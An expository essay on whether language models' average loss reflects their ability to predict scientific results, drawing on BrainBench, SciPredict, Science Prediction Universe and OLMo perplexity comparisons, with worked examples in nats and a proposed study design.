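*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test that removes most of the effect of wording. Each case pairs a real abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result. The change might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "decreases" with "increases", but the altered abstract has to remain coherent. The model's answer is the version with lower perplexity.

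Suppose a 250-token abstract reports that a drug "increased" activity in a brain region, and the altered version says "decreased". The table gives the losses, in nats, of three invented models.

| Model | Loss on the other 249 tokens | Probability of "increased" | Probability of "decreased" | Loss on "increased" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 580 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Better at wording | 540 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
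| Better at science | 580 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 |

The second model has the lowest loss on the abstract and on the word that states the result. But it has only learned that one of these two verbs is likely to come next, and it has no idea which. The loss on the true word is the sum of two parts:

−ln p(increased) = −ln p(either verb) − ln p(increased, given either verb)

The second term measures how well each model predicts the result. It is 0.69 nats for the first two models, the same as for a coin toss, and 0.29 for the third, which gives the true result three times the probability of the false one. Comparing the two abstracts cancels the first term and the loss on all the other words. The third model's perplexity is 10.22 on the real abstract and 10.27 on the altered one, so it picks the real one, while each of the other two models has the same perplexity on both.

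In practice the cancellation is less exact, because later words also provide evidence. Luo and colleagues compared the two versions token by token. In what appears to be about 20 percent of the abstracts, a model gave the wrong version a higher probability at the first altered word but the right one a higher probability by the end. A result that seems unlikely when first stated may fit better with the interpretation that follows.

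Reading order also changes where the loss occurs. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed text did very well on BrainBench. This is plausible because the probability of a whole text is the same whether its token probabilities are multiplied from the front or the back. A model that reads backwards can use the result to predict the method. Knowing how the two fit together lowers its loss on the tokens that describe the method, so this knowledge does not belong to any fixed set of "insight tokens".

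### Models and experts on BrainBench

Luo and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 cases written by neuroscientists. The models chose the real abstract 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 people with neuroscience training. These people averaged ten years' experience, and many were doctoral students. Human accuracy rose to 66.2 percent when only the answers of those who rated their expertise on a case in the top 20 percent were counted.

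The models needed the rest of the abstract to tell the real results from the altered ones. Their accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues gave them only the sentences where the two versions differed. It also fell, but by less, when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield, so the models were using the particular study's background and methods. Their confidence, measured by the size of the perplexity difference between the versions, was higher when they chose correctly.

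The models also tended to have trouble with the same cases. The rank correlation of difficulty was 0.75 between models but only 0.15 between models and people. People mostly got different cases wrong, so combining their judgements with the models' could be useful.

A model could score well on BrainBench because it had already seen the abstracts in training. Text that is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict has probably been memorised, so the team compared each abstract's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. Articles known to be in some models' training data did not show it either, so the check can detect text that a model has seen many times but not an article it has seen once.

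Two other checks are more convincing. Abstracts from early 2023 are more likely than later ones to have had a preprint in the training data, yet the models did no better on them. Luo and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022, excluding preprints and the test abstracts, and the largest version still did better than the experts.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
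|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, neuroscience only | 124 million | 63% |
| GPT-2 large, neuroscience only | 774 million | 72% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 main models | about 7 to 180 billion | 81.4% |

Accuracy rose with size among the small models but was roughly flat from 7 billion parameters up. With 200 cases, the standard error is almost 3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small improvement from size. Phi-3 matched much larger models, and Luo and colleagues attribute this result to its carefully chosen training data. Further training of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience raised its accuracy by 3 percent.

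The flat part of the curve suggests that average loss can keep falling as models grow, with little or no improvement in predicting results. The models may have reached the limit of what anyone could predict from these abstracts, or they may all lack the same understanding. A test in which models choose between two abstracts cannot show which explanation is right.

### The contribution of a result to average loss

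BrainBench also gives a rough estimate of how much predicting results can reduce loss. A well-calibrated forecaster who is right 81.4 percent of the time on questions with two equally likely answers has a loss 0.21 to 0.44 nats lower per question than one who guesses, depending on how much the forecaster's confidence varies. At TinyLlama's accuracy of 70.5 percent, the reduction is 0.09 to 0.28 nats. Going from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 0.14 nats per result.

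Between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, the loss on ordinary abstracts in Zhang and Evans's data fell by about 0.25 nats per token, or 63 nats over 250 tokens. The improvement in predicting the result would be about 0.2 percent of that drop. These are different models, so the comparison is approximate, but the percentage would have to be wrong by a large factor for the loss on abstracts to show progress in predicting results.

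The share is even smaller in full papers. Academic PDFs in Olmo 3's training mix average 9,600 tokens. If each contained one such result, an improvement of 0.14 nats on that result would lower the average loss over the whole mix by about 0.000002 nats, one fifteenth of the drop in the earlier illustration of insight tokens. Detecting that drop would take about 2 trillion test tokens if the paired differences had a spread of 1 nat. Repeating the result later in the paper would add little, because the model can copy it from the first mention.

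Most papers report more than one result, and a result is often a number or mechanism with many possible values. The true contribution could therefore be several times larger. BrainBench also tests an easier skill than stating a result, because the model only has to recognise the right answer.

### Predicting results without seeing them

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked models to predict the results of experiments from descriptions of them. The 405 questions come from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a number or an explanation. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were right 14 to 26 percent of the time, and human experts about 20 percent. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions and lowest on numerical ones. These scores are not comparable with BrainBench's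 81 percent, because much of the difference must come from the harder format.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable without the experiment to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20 percent regardless of the confidence or predictability they reported. Models' confidence was informative on BrainBench, but Luo and colleagues calculated it from token probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence does not reflect.

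Background knowledge selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. The models were limited partly by how well they chose which facts mattered to an experiment, a skill that a low loss on textbooks and papers does not require.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that could search the web, write code and run simulations for up to eight hours. Each task was to rank a set of experiments by outcome, such as chemical reactions by yield. The 100 public tasks came from recent papers, and another 16 came from unpublished laboratory work. The rules forbade agents from looking up the published results.

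On the public tasks, the systems' average rank correlations with the measured outcomes ranged from 0.23 to 0.48, where random guessing gives 0. Twelve of the 13 systems also beat chance on the unpublished experiments, which could not have been in their training data. This is good evidence that models can predict some new results. The public scores may understate what the agents can do, because Tu and colleagues chose most of those tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by one model's scores in a pilot. They also left out series that simply rise or fall with a single variable.

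The agents' rankings agreed more closely with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents often relied on simple rules, such as assuming that an outcome would rise steadily with some property, or calculated quantities that did not determine the result. Models trained on similar text can share expectations, so high agreement between them, as in Zhang and Evans's study, is weak evidence that those expectations are right.

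More reasoning did not help noticeably either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium, but its score did not rise. Luo and colleagues had suspected something similar for neuroscience, where they thought prediction depends more on many noisy signals than on a chain of deductions.

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's ability to predict which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of research ideas, mostly about language processing, to test whether models can predict which idea in a pair did better on a given benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 20.1 to 77.1 percent. Guessing would be expected to score 50 percent, so the untuned model must often have failed to give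 a usable answer. Even so, the fine-tuned model did better than much larger ones. The model's pretraining loss would not have shown this improvement, because both versions were built on the same pretrained model.

### Surprising and routine papers at different model sizes

There appears to be no published study of whether loss falls with model size at the same rate on surprising papers as on routine ones. Zhang and Evans's figures allow a crude comparison of two model sizes. The last column below approximates the drop in average loss as the difference between the logarithms of the average perplexities.

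| Papers | OLMo-1B perplexity | OLMo-7B perplexity | Approximate drop in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by scholars as surprising | 21.80 | 16.22 | 0.30 |
| Named by scholars as unsurprising | 13.12 | 10.38 | 0.23 |
| On lists of notable science | 18.70 | 14.31 | 0.27 |
| All natural and social sciences | 13.62 | 10.58 | 0.25 |

The larger model improved at least as much on the surprising abstracts as on the others, with a loss 9 to 10 percent lower in each row. But the samples are small, and nearly all of the improvement could come from predicting the wording better rather than the results.

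A proper study would use models of at least five sizes with the same training data and tokenizer. Experts would select surprising and routine papers published after the training cutoff, matched by field, journal, month and length. Experts should not choose them by perplexity, because that would favour abstracts on which one model happened to do badly, and the next model would then seem to improve. For each paper, the researchers would write an altered version of the result, as in BrainBench. At every model size, they would measure the loss on the whole abstract, the loss on the words that state the result, and the difference in loss between the real and altered versions.

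If the difference grew with model size at the same rate for both groups, the average loss could be a guide to progress on surprising results, even though those results contribute almost nothing to it. If the difference stopped growing for surprising papers while the loss on their abstracts kept falling, the average would be misleading. Distinguishing an accuracy of 80 percent from one of 75 percent at three standard errors takes about 1,250 pairs in each group, so BrainBench's 200 cases would be too few. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4 could write altered abstracts nearly as good as human-written ones, so a set of that size is feasible.

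The researchers would also need to know which results were predictable at all. The experts in *SciPredict* could judge this fairly well, so a panel could rate how predictable each experiment is before learning its outcome. Surprising results that the panel considered predictable in principle would be the most informative, because a model's failure to predict them would more likely reflect missing insight than missing facts.

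Larger models might even have a higher loss on some discoveries. Suppose the existing literature strongly suggests "increased" and a new experiment finds "decreased". A small model that has learned nothing about the field splits the probability evenly between the two words, so its loss on "decreased" is 0.69 nats. A larger model that has learned the literature gives "decreased" only 10 percent, so its loss is 2.30 nats. Luo and colleagues make a related point about their own test: a result that a model predicts with high confidence may be only an incremental advance, while one that contradicts the model's prediction may reveal an error in the literature.
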